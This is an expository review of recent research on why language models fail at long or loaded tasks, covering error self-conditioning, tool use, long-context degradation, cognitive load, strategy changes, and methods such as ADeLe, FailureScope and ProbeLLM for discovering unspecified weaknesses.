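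Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write any reasoning before answering. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task requires no extra knowledge and all but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time.

Each turn combines looking up a value, reading the current total and adding. The models were much more reliable over many turns when they had to do only one of these at a time.

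Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple results are also failures of execution, since a model that makes many correct moves evidently has the right plan. Their argument is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but less so for River Crossing with three pairs, where the first illegal move came as early as move four.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

If errors were independent, a model would be as accurate in turn 100 as in turn 1. To check this, Sinha and colleagues measured whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a model has written 50 where the true total is 45, and the next word is worth 7, an answer of 57 counts as correct. Accuracy measured this way still fell steadily from turn to turn.

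The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversations were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The more errors were added to the history, the less accurate they became. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

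Increasing model size helped with only one of the two causes. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the conversation reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. However, removing them works only because this task never needs anything older than the last total.

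Reasoning models may still be affected by their own mistakes despite this result. The experiment injected errors into earlier turns, whereas a model solving an Apple puzzle makes its mistakes within one long answer. The experiment didn't test whether an error early in a chain of thought makes later errors in the same chain more likely.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle two. DeepSeek-R1 managed about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly, so the gain seems to come from working in sequence and not merely from using more computation.

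### What running code changes

A model that makes mistakes while carrying out a known method should do much better if a computer carries out the method instead. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, using a task in which the model works out a hidden rule one clause at a time.

Each example is a row of zeros and ones. Twelve of the digits act as switches. Each clause names three switches and is satisfied if all three are on. The rest of the row shows which clauses are active, and the row's label is 1 if an odd number of active clauses are satisfied. The model receives the clauses found so far and 32 new rows in which the next clause is active. It must name the next clause's three switches.

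To do this, it must remove the effect of the known clauses from every row. Suppose a row has the label 1 and three of its active known clauses are satisfied. Three is already odd, so the new clause isn't satisfied in that row. Once the model has done this for all the rows, the answer is the set of switches that are on in every row where the new clause is satisfied.

The depth of a problem is the number of known clauses. On average, half of them are active in each row, so the model has to check about 240 clauses at depth 15 and about 4,080 at depth 255. Koplow and colleagues always supplied the correct earlier clauses, so a model couldn't fail because of mistakes in previous steps. They tested two leading models at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to run code:

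| Model | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no code | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing succeeds once in 220 attempts, so both models were close to chance at depth 255 without code. (Server errors ended another four of Sol's attempts with code.)

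The models could evidently work out what to calculate at every depth, because they wrote programs that did it, but they couldn't perform thousands of small operations in their own text without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues defend testing without tools by asking how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. The results on this task answer that question, because models that almost always failed to carry out the steps in text still wrote code that almost always worked.

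The help could also have come from thinking about the problem as a programmer would, or from having several chances to revise. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two small Qwen3 reasoning models. After a model had solved depth 31 with code, it had to solve depth 32 with the working program still in view but without running any code. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise didn't help. Seeing the correct program didn't help these models unless an external tool could run it. The same control would be informative on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, which are far better at working without running code.

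These results, too, could occur without the sudden change that the word "collapse" suggests. A constant error rate per check that gives Opus 60% success over 240 checks would give it about 1% over the roughly 2,000 checks at depth 127, close to the 3% it achieved. The study tested only three depths, with ten attempts at the easiest, which is too little data to show whether the error rate per check rises as the sequence gets longer.

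Code helps only when someone can write down the procedure exactly. Sinha and colleagues make this point about tools in general, and add that calling the right tools in the right order is itself a long task that a model must execute reliably.

Deeper problems also have longer prompts, because the model has to read every known clause. The extra reading could cause some of the failures that look like calculation errors. Separating the effects of depth and prompt length would require problems with the same number of dependent steps but different amounts of text, for example by padding short prompts with irrelevant material or stating long ones more compactly. The experiments with invented conversation histories held length fixed and changed the content to isolate the effect of errors, and they showed that length alone lowers accuracy in smaller models.

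## Long inputs, added load and changes of strategy

If a prompt lists the prices of fifty items, followed by a long essay and then a question about the total price of three of the items, the model may fail to find the prices, or find them but not use them. The length of the text may also interfere with the addition, even if nothing in the essay could be confused with a price.

Models often fail to find information in long inputs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, NoLiMa, the question shares no words with the sentence that answers it, so a model can't find the sentence by matching words. Thirteen models did well on inputs of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, eleven of them had less than half of their short-input accuracy, although all thirteen supposedly accept at least 128,000. These results don't show whether length would still affect accuracy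 if a model found everything it needed.

### When a model can find everything

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out retrieval failure as a cause of worse performance on long inputs. They used short problems that models usually solve: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks, and sums of three numbers from a list of fifty. The necessary information came first and the question last, with unrelated essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

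At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as in the short version. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. To find out why, Du and colleagues replaced the essays in Llama and a small Mistral model with material that should distract less:

| Replacement for the essays | What could still cause harm | Fall in accuracy at 30,000 tokens |
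|---|---|---|
| Spaces between the information and the question | The spaces and the distance | 7 to 48 points |
| Spaces before the information | The spaces | Up to 20 points |
| Tokens that the model can't attend to, between the information and the question | The distance | 8 to 50 points |

With the hidden tokens, the model attends to exactly the same text as in the short version, so distance alone can lower accuracy. Du and colleagues relate this to earlier work on biases that models acquire in training about where information appears. But accuracy also fell when the information was right next to the question. Llama and Mistral represent position by the distance between tokens, so moving the information and the question together should make little difference. The spaces themselves probably caused that fall, so the harm from "length alone" seems to have at least two sources.

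The abstract reports falls of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points and Gemini 2.0 never lost more than 11. Gemini did better at school mathematics with the extra spaces. A Claude model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude may have refused to answer or used a format that the scoring missed. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, so perfect retrieval is only an assumption for those models.

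Even for Llama and Mistral, reciting the information on request doesn't show that the model retrieved it while solving the problem. Du and colleagues propose a remedy that would help whether or not it did. The model first recites the relevant information, then receives a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy at school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about long collections of documents. Mistral's large gain shows that many of its failures were not capability limits, since the same weights could solve the problems from a shorter prompt.

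### Searches that end too early

When a model searches the web, much of its context is its own earlier attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open-weight models on three sets of difficult search questions. The models could take up to 100 turns and had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Another language model classified how each search ended, and its labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of the 300 cases the experts checked.

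Accuracy fell sharply as searches got longer. In short searches, wrong answers were more often confident. In long ones, even well before their context windows were full, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer they admitted they hadn't confirmed. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways.

The cause may be difficulty rather than length, because searches on easy questions end quickly and the long searches that remain are on hard ones. Xia and colleagues therefore grouped questions by how often a model solved them in five attempts. Even on questions that a model solved at least four times, the failed attempts often ended with the model giving up or offering an uncertain answer. Since the model could answer these questions, it had probably stopped too early.

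Telling the models to continue made almost no difference. It lowered GLM-4.7's share of such endings on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. When GLM-4.7 instead replaced its history with a summary each time the history reached 32,000 tokens, the share fell to 1.4%. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, but 41.6% of searches ended without an answer, up from none, because the model ran out of turns or context. GLM-4.7 also made more than twice as many tool calls, so the accuracy gain may come from more searching rather than a clearer context. Still, the two interventions suggest that the record of failed attempts affects when a model stops.

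### Three errors in a copying task

Load can also increase while length stays the same. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model reads a stream of updates to several quantities and must give the latest value of each. At a fixed length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two quantities but less than 5% accurate with 46.

In Kutomanov's own task, a model copies a text of random words while applying rules that each replace one word with another. He can vary the length of the text, the number of rules, and the share of words that have a rule. His first study, in October 2026, measured only whether the right replacement appeared in the right place, so a model that skipped a line could apply every rule correctly and still score low.

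In November, Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, matched answers to the correct text by content instead of line number. If a model writes lines 1 to 4, repeats lines 2 to 4 and then finishes the text, this method treats the repeated lines as an insertion. The old method would have compared them with lines 5 to 7 and marked them wrong. The new method gives three measures:

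- Synchronization, P_sync, is the share of positions where the answer and the correct text still correspond. Omitted and inserted words lower it.
- Rule execution, H, is the share of correct replacements among words that have a rule and are still in the right place.
- Misfires, F, are replacements of words that have no rule, as a share of such words that are still in the right place.

If π is the share of words with a rule, the expected share of correct positions is

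P_correct = P_sync × [πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

Suppose 20 of the 100 words in a text have a replacement rule, and the model skips a line of ten words, two of which have a rule. P_sync is then 0.9. If the model correctly replaces 17 of the remaining 18 words that have a rule and wrongly replaces one of the 72 that don't, H is 17/18, or 0.944, and F is 1/72, or 0.014. The formula gives 0.88, which matches the 88 correct words.

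Reanalysing GPT-4o mini's earlier answers, Kutomanov found that at most 16% of the recorded failures were wrong replacements in the right place. The others came from losing the place or from the old method's inability to match the lines. He then measured seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA:

| What increases | Keeping the place | Applying rules | Leaving other words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
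| Distance into the answer | Worse in all 7 | Worse in all 7 | Better in only 3 |
| Length of the text | Worse in 5, better in 1 | Worse in 6 | Worse in 4, better in 3 |
| Share of words with a rule | Worse in all 7 | Worse in 3, better in 2 | Worse in all 7 |
| Number of rules | Worse in 2, better in 3 | Worse in 5 | Varies |
| Rule's position in the list | Not applicable | Worse in all 7 | Not applicable |

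In the two middle columns, models missing from a count showed little or no clear change.

A single score would hide these differences. For example, as more words were given rules, the two Gemini models applied the rules more reliably but also replaced more words that had no rule. A greater tendency to replace any word would explain both changes without any change in how well the models remember the rules. Kutomanov does not explain the improvements.

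The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Kutomanov estimates that raising the share of words with a rule from its lowest level to 100% multiplies GPT-4.1 mini's odds of losing its place by 5.7 trillion. Nobody could observe so large a change directly, because the error rate at the lowest level would be far too low to measure. The figures for misfires at 100% also extend the fitted curves to a point where no misfire can occur, because every word has a rule.

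Kutomanov's thresholds also depend on the analysis. In October, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy. In November, its limit was 36.4 rules at 50% accuracy, even though lowering the standard and leaving out failures where the model lost its place should both have raised the limit. The two figures aren't comparable because he had added harder tests and changed the statistical model.

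### Harder problems and harder presentation

Psychologists distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from a problem itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the problem is presented. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They wrote several versions of each problem and tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The problems were mathematical word problems, analogies with a hidden rule, and chains of events in which one thing turns into another.

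Some of the largest effects didn't depend on length. Mixing the sentences of several word problems together lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt contained the same sentences. Adding a second task to the word problems lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points. Accuracy on the chains of events fell from 91.3% to 54.4% when the models had to infer a detail that the original version stated. This change may affect more than the presentation, because it requires an extra inference.

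To distinguish the two kinds of load inside a model, Gupta and colleagues calculated 30 summary numbers from its activity as it read a prompt, including the strength of the activity and how much the hidden states changed between layers. They then trained a small classifier on these numbers to tell the easy and hard presentations of a problem apart. On new problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.705 for missing details to 1.000 for the number of irrelevant problems in the prompt.

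They then made the mathematics problems and analogies harder while keeping the presentation the same. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points on mathematics and 56.6 points on analogies, but the classifier's score moved by only about 6% of the usual gap between easy and hard presentations, up for mathematics and down for analogies. The score is therefore not just a measure of difficulty.

There is less evidence that the classifier measures a general state of overload. When the researchers left one type of load out of the training data, the average AUROC for that type was only 0.650, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier may have learned to recognize specific text features, such as mixed-up sentences or a second question. Repeating the test on untrained networks would help check this.

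Gupta and colleagues shifted hidden states away from the direction associated with harmful presentation while two Qwen3 models answered questions about contracts and scientific papers. This raised scores by an average of only 0.42 points out of 100. In a group of four models that included these two, adding irrelevant documents had lowered scores by 22 to 27 points. The direction they found therefore seems to account for little of the harm, or shifting hidden states away from it is a poor way to undo that harm.

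### What would show a change of strategy

Lower accuracy under load may only mean that the same method fails more often. Suppose a model uses grammar to work out who did what in a sentence, and under load this fails for a fraction q of sentences. If the model then guesses between yes and no, its accuracy is 1 − q/2 on both plausible and implausible sentences. If it instead assumes the most plausible meaning, its accuracy stays at 100% on plausible sentences and falls to 1 − q on implausible ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is again 1 − q/2, so distinguishing guessing from reliance on plausibility requires comparing accuracy on the two kinds of sentence.

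To test whether added load makes a model change strategy, researchers should give the same model items on which the old and new methods produce different answers, both with and without the load. Extra text that requires no work shouldn't produce the same shift in answers, and a general habit such as answering "yes" shouldn't explain it. A change in hidden states strengthens the case if altering those states also alters the answers.

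Du and colleagues' experiments don't meet this standard, because they measured how often models were wrong and not whether the errors pointed to a different method. Neither does the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 counted while following a chain of links, for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues found changes in hidden states, but any change to a prompt alters those. The long searches are better evidence, because the models began to end them differently and shortening the history reversed this. However, summarizing removed both text and failed attempts, so the result doesn't show which made the models stop. For the Gemini models, the opposite trends in missed replacements and misfires suggest a change in how readily they replace words, but this inference depends on Kutomanov's fitted curves.

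### Understanding sentences while doing sums

People with little attention to spare rely more on plausibility and less on grammar. For example, they may understand "the cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether a second task has this effect on seven language models.

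They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In the dual task, the model had to solve the sums and then answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence. To control for the clutter and extra length, they also gave the model the same text and told it to ignore the sums. In a third condition, the sentence contained no sums. They kept only sentence types that the model understood well without sums, and only dual-task trials in which it solved the sums correctly.

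The plausibility gap is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, this gap tended to be wider when they solved the sums than when they ignored them. The shift was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which were close to 100% accurate throughout. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, generally had as much trouble when they ignored the sums, so the presence of the sums alone could explain their errors. In an earlier study that Emura and Sugawara cite, longer sentences made models less accurate on both plausible and implausible sentences.

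The types of error also fit a change of strategy. GPT-4o often misread passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small grammatical words, this becomes "bartender blend cocktail", which sounds plausible. All three models made the most errors on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where the main words also suggest a plausible event. The models seem to have relied on both the order of the main words and plausibility.

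A tendency to answer "yes" could produce some of these errors. After "the cocktail blended the bartender", a model with this tendency may answer "yes" to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" even if it interpreted the sentence correctly. But if the question is "Did the cocktail blend the bartender?", the correct answer is "yes", and a reader who relies on plausibility will say "no". The three models showed a wider plausibility gap for both kinds of question, so a tendency to answer "yes" can't be the whole explanation.

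If a model writes out the results of the sums before it answers, the control for length is incomplete, because only the dual task puts this extra text between the sentence and the answer. Errors were most frequent with 30-digit sums, which are harder but also take more text to answer. Having the model copy results it is given would separate the effect of this text from the effect of calculating. Even so, the evidence for GPT-4o is fairly good, because its errors became more frequent in the sentences where the suspected strategy would cause them.

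Emura and Sugawara also tested people. The plausibility gap was 6.4 points when participants did the sums, 3.5 when they ignored them and 2.5 when there were no sums. Only 14 of the 33 participants met the accuracy requirements, too few for a statistical test.

### Learning a map from the prompt

More text can also help a model, by giving it enough examples to represent familiar words in a new way. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B in *ICLR* ("In-Context Learning of Representations"). They placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They then generated a list of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, and gave the model only this list. They scored its next-word prediction by the total probability it gave to neighbours of the last word.

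To see whether the hidden states reflected the grid, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over a stretch of up to 50 tokens and calculated

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would also be zero if all words had the same state, so the researchers repeated the analysis with standardized states. The results were similar but noisier.

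As the list got longer, the energy fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states came to resemble the grid. Accuracy first improved slowly and then quickly, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast improvement began. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the accuracy curve and took the point where they meet as the transition point. Larger grids needed more context to reach it, and the relation followed a power law:

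T ≈ c × N^a,

where T is the context length at the transition, N is the size of the grid, and c and a are constants. Under such a law, doubling the size always multiplies the context needed by the same factor.

The transition may be less sudden than it looks. The curve shows context length on a logarithmic scale, which would make even accuracy that rose by the same amount with each extra word look slow at first and then fast. Park and colleagues suggest that the transition might occur when enough known links join the separate groups of words into one large network. They call this a loose analogy and say testing it would require much larger graphs. The analogy also doesn't fit a single random walk very well, because the links a walk reveals are always connected to each other.

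A simpler explanation is that the model just copies neighbours it has already seen. Park and colleagues estimate that a given word has appeared in a list of l words with probability

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l,

where n is the number of different words. With 25 words, this is 64% after 25 steps and 98% after 100. Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve, or a second one that required each word to appear twice. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not a copying process that becomes more reliable with each further example.

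The grid in the hidden states could also have a simple cause. If "apple" usually follows its neighbours, attention will mix a little of each neighbour into its average state, so neighbours will look similar even if the model hasn't inferred the grid. In a preliminary intervention, however, changing the states along the plot's main directions affected the model's accuracy, which suggests that the arrangement matters for its predictions.

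A new arrangement doesn't necessarily replace the old one. In another test, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week around a ring in scrambled order. The two strongest directions in the hidden states still showed the usual order, and the new order appeared in the next two. Even so, with enough context, the model predicted the days according to the new order.

These results show that the model's hidden states change with context and probably contribute to its predictions. They don't establish that the model switches from copying to using a map, because both methods predict links it has already seen. A better test would use links that the walk hasn't shown. If the model has seen three sides of a square on the grid, a map would let it predict the fourth, but copying wouldn't. If it could predict such links only after the transition point, that would be good evidence of a change of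 strategy.

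## Searching for failures that no one has specified

A researcher who varies the number of a's in a list can find out where a model stops counting correctly. The same test can't reveal that the model also misreads a certain kind of sentence, because nobody thought to ask. To find weaknesses that no one suspected, researchers test models on many kinds of task and look for patterns in the failures. There are four main ways to do this:

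| Starting point | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published failures and theories of human thinking | Sort the known failures and write tests for others that a theory predicts | A list of kinds of failure |
| Existing test questions | Rate what each question demands and compare the ratings with a model's success | A profile of the model's abilities |
| Many models' results on the same questions | Group the questions that the same models fail | Clusters of questions |
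| A few questions or a topic, and a model that writes new questions | Let the answers so far guide the next question | A collection of questions around the model's failures |

### Sorting the failures already known

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies published failures by type of reasoning and type of failure. Embodied reasoning involves physical interaction with the world, informal reasoning covers intuitive judgments such as what another person believes, and formal reasoning follows the rules of logic, mathematics or code. Fundamental failures come from how models are built and trained and affect many tasks, limitations affect one area of application, and robustness failures occur when a small change in wording makes a model fail a task it had seemed able to do.

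One example of a robustness failure in informal reasoning comes from false-belief tests, in which someone looks for an object where they left it because they don't know it has moved. Song and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard versions but remain unreliable when the details change slightly.

The categories overlap. The survey classes cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to information early in a prompt, as both fundamental and robustness failures. It attributes them to the architecture, human biases in the training text, and training on the preferences of biased human raters. Of these causes, only the architecture is fixed once a developer has chosen it, so a failure the survey calls fundamental isn't necessarily a capability limit.

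A survey is also limited to failures that someone has looked for and published. Song and colleagues note that research on these failures usually begins with a simple test that a model fails badly, followed by larger studies to confirm the result. A category may therefore have few entries because models do well in it or because few people have tested it.

### Sentences that mislead human readers

Theories of human language processing can suggest new tests. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer, and have to revise this when they reach "ran". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested 31 models on four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other structures that people find hard,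 such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Each sentence had an easier counterpart. For the deer sentence, it was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about garden-path sentences, compared with 93.7% of those about the other structures. At high effort, its accuracy on the four kinds of garden-path sentence rose by 29 to 55 points, to an average of about 88%, so the low score is not a capability limit.

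The scoring is also open to question. For the sentence about the deer, the question was "Did the man hunt the deer?" and the expected answer was "no", but the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, and a reader could reasonably guess that it was the deer. People gave the expected answer only 13% of the time, and only 19% of the time for the easier version, which has no misleading word order. GPT-5 did no better on the easier version. Its 32% score on this kind of sentence therefore probably reflects a plausible guess about the hunt more than a misreading of the grammar. On the other three kinds, GPT-5 did better on the easier versions, which is what a garden-path effect would produce.

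Tests from psychology also direct the search towards tasks that people find hard, so they would not have led anyone to ask a model to count a long row of a's, which people find easy.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from existing questions. Their collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and each question is rated on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each question also has a separate number for how hard its answer is to guess.

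GPT-4o assigned the ratings, using written descriptions of each level with three example questions. Its ratings correlated with the consensus of five human raters at 0.86 on average. A false-belief test might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues measure an ability by fitting a logistic curve like the one for time horizons, with the demand level in place of human time. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, they used only the questions in which no other demand exceeded the demand for that knowledge, about 3,800 in all. The model got 62% of them right, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. It should therefore answer most level 3 questions correctly and fail most at level 5.

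The ability of 4.3 is more stable than the average of 62%. If the collection contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same.

Repeating this for every scale gives a profile of 18 abilities. In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the profile suggests that the second ability is the reason, since the question demands level 4 and the model has only level 2.

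The method doesn't hold the other demands fixed, which makes the explanation less certain. Questions at level 1 of natural science have every other demand at 1 or below, while those at level 5 can have other demands as high as 5. So part of the fall in Llama's success may come from harder reasoning in the questions that need more knowledge. Comparing questions that need different levels of knowledge but have the same reasoning ratings would separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning.

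Ability estimates above 5 are especially uncertain. Half the weight in each fit goes to an artificial point that assumes no success at level 20. Llama's 4.3 lies within the range of the data, but the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the level where their curves cross 50% depends heavily on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have few good questions at this level and propose extending the scales to 10. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the extension is even more necessary for measuring current models.

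### Predicting success on new questions

To test whether the ratings can predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on each model's results. It received only the 18 ratings and the number for guessing. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones; 0.5 is chance:

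| What the predictor used | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had their largest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a prediction is most useful, but their AUROC for o1 still fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Training the random forest took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned Llama.

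These figures show that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty. They do not directly test the ability profiles, because the random forest learned its own rules from the ratings and never used numbers such as Llama's 4.3.

A profile also can't describe a weakness that none of its scales covers, but it can help researchers find one. If a model keeps failing questions that it should pass according to the predictor, a researcher can collect those questions and look for what they have in common.

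Some of these surprises may come from a model's tendencies, not from a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a model with a preference for red that must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. More of an ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak, so they model success as

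P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the range that allows success, a sets how steeply success falls outside it, and A scales the highest value to 1. They pushed models from six families towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion. Abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone.

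### Grouping questions by which models fail them

The ADeLe scales reflect what researchers believe tasks demand. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups tasks by which models fail them. If the same models fail a chemistry question and a programming task, the two may share a hidden difficulty.

Saban collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Saban represented each task mainly by which of the 18 models passed or failed it, with a small weight given to the meaning of its text. A clustering program grouped similar tasks into 25 clusters, and GPT-5.4 wrote a label for each. Most clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

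The silhouette score measures how distinct such clusters are. For each task, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other tasks in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means a clear separation, and a score near 0 means that the task lies between two clusters. The average for FailureScope was 0.12. A typical task with that score would be at a distance of 0.88 from its own cluster if the nearest other one were at 1. Many tasks could therefore almost as easily belong to a neighbouring cluster, and the 25 groups are better read as regions of a continuous spread than as 25 separate kinds of failure.

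Saban calls the score modest but argues that the structure is real. As evidence, he shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, which preserves how often the model passes but destroys any link between models. None of the shuffled versions scored as high as the real data. But he kept the original clusters each time, and clusters fitted to one dataset will usually suit it better than a shuffled version, even if the original pattern was partly noise. Forming new clusters after every shuffle would be a fairer test, but Saban avoided this because of the computing time.

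Missing data are a bigger problem. More than half the entries in the table of passes and fails were empty, because twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. Filling them with zeros would have raised the silhouette score from 0.12 to 0.77, but probably only because tasks with the same gaps would share a block of identical zeros, and the program would group them by which results were missing.

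Some of the recorded failures also look like scoring errors. All four leading models failed the same 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. That is 71%, whereas four models guessing independently would all be wrong on only 32%. On a cluster of questions about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% and the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring misread the newer models' answers, in which case some clusters reflect a fault in the test.

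The clusters did help to choose a small set of tests. For each model in turn, Saban built the clusters from the other 17 and used a sample of tasks to estimate the ranking of the held-out model's weaknesses. He compared this with the full ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster gave 0.81, sampling by benchmark 0.64 and random sampling 0.34. With 100 tasks, sampling by benchmark was slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.74. The rankings order clusters by failure rate, so the comparison favours a method that samples every cluster. Any scoring errors would also appear in the rankings alongside the real weaknesses.

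### Letting failures guide the next question

All the approaches so far depend on questions that people have already written or on theories about where to look. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new questions, concentrating on areas where the tested model fails.

The search starts with benchmark questions and builds two trees, in which each new question branches from an earlier one. In the broad tree, the program groups the questions so far by topic, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts for a question on a different topic. In the local tree, it prompts for a small variation on one question, such as the same problem about another person or place.

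To decide which question v to branch from, the program calculates

E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where N(v) is the number of new questions it has already produced by going through v, E(v) is how many of those the model failed, and N(u) is the same count as N(v) for the question one level up. The first part favours places with many failures and the second favours places that the program has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance.

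Suppose one question has led to 20 new questions, 10 of which produced failures, another has led to 2 that produced none, and N(u) is 22. With β = 0.5, the first question scores 0.70 and the second 0.62, so the program continues from the first. With β = 1, the scores are 0.89 and 1.24, so it continues from the second, which it has tried less often.

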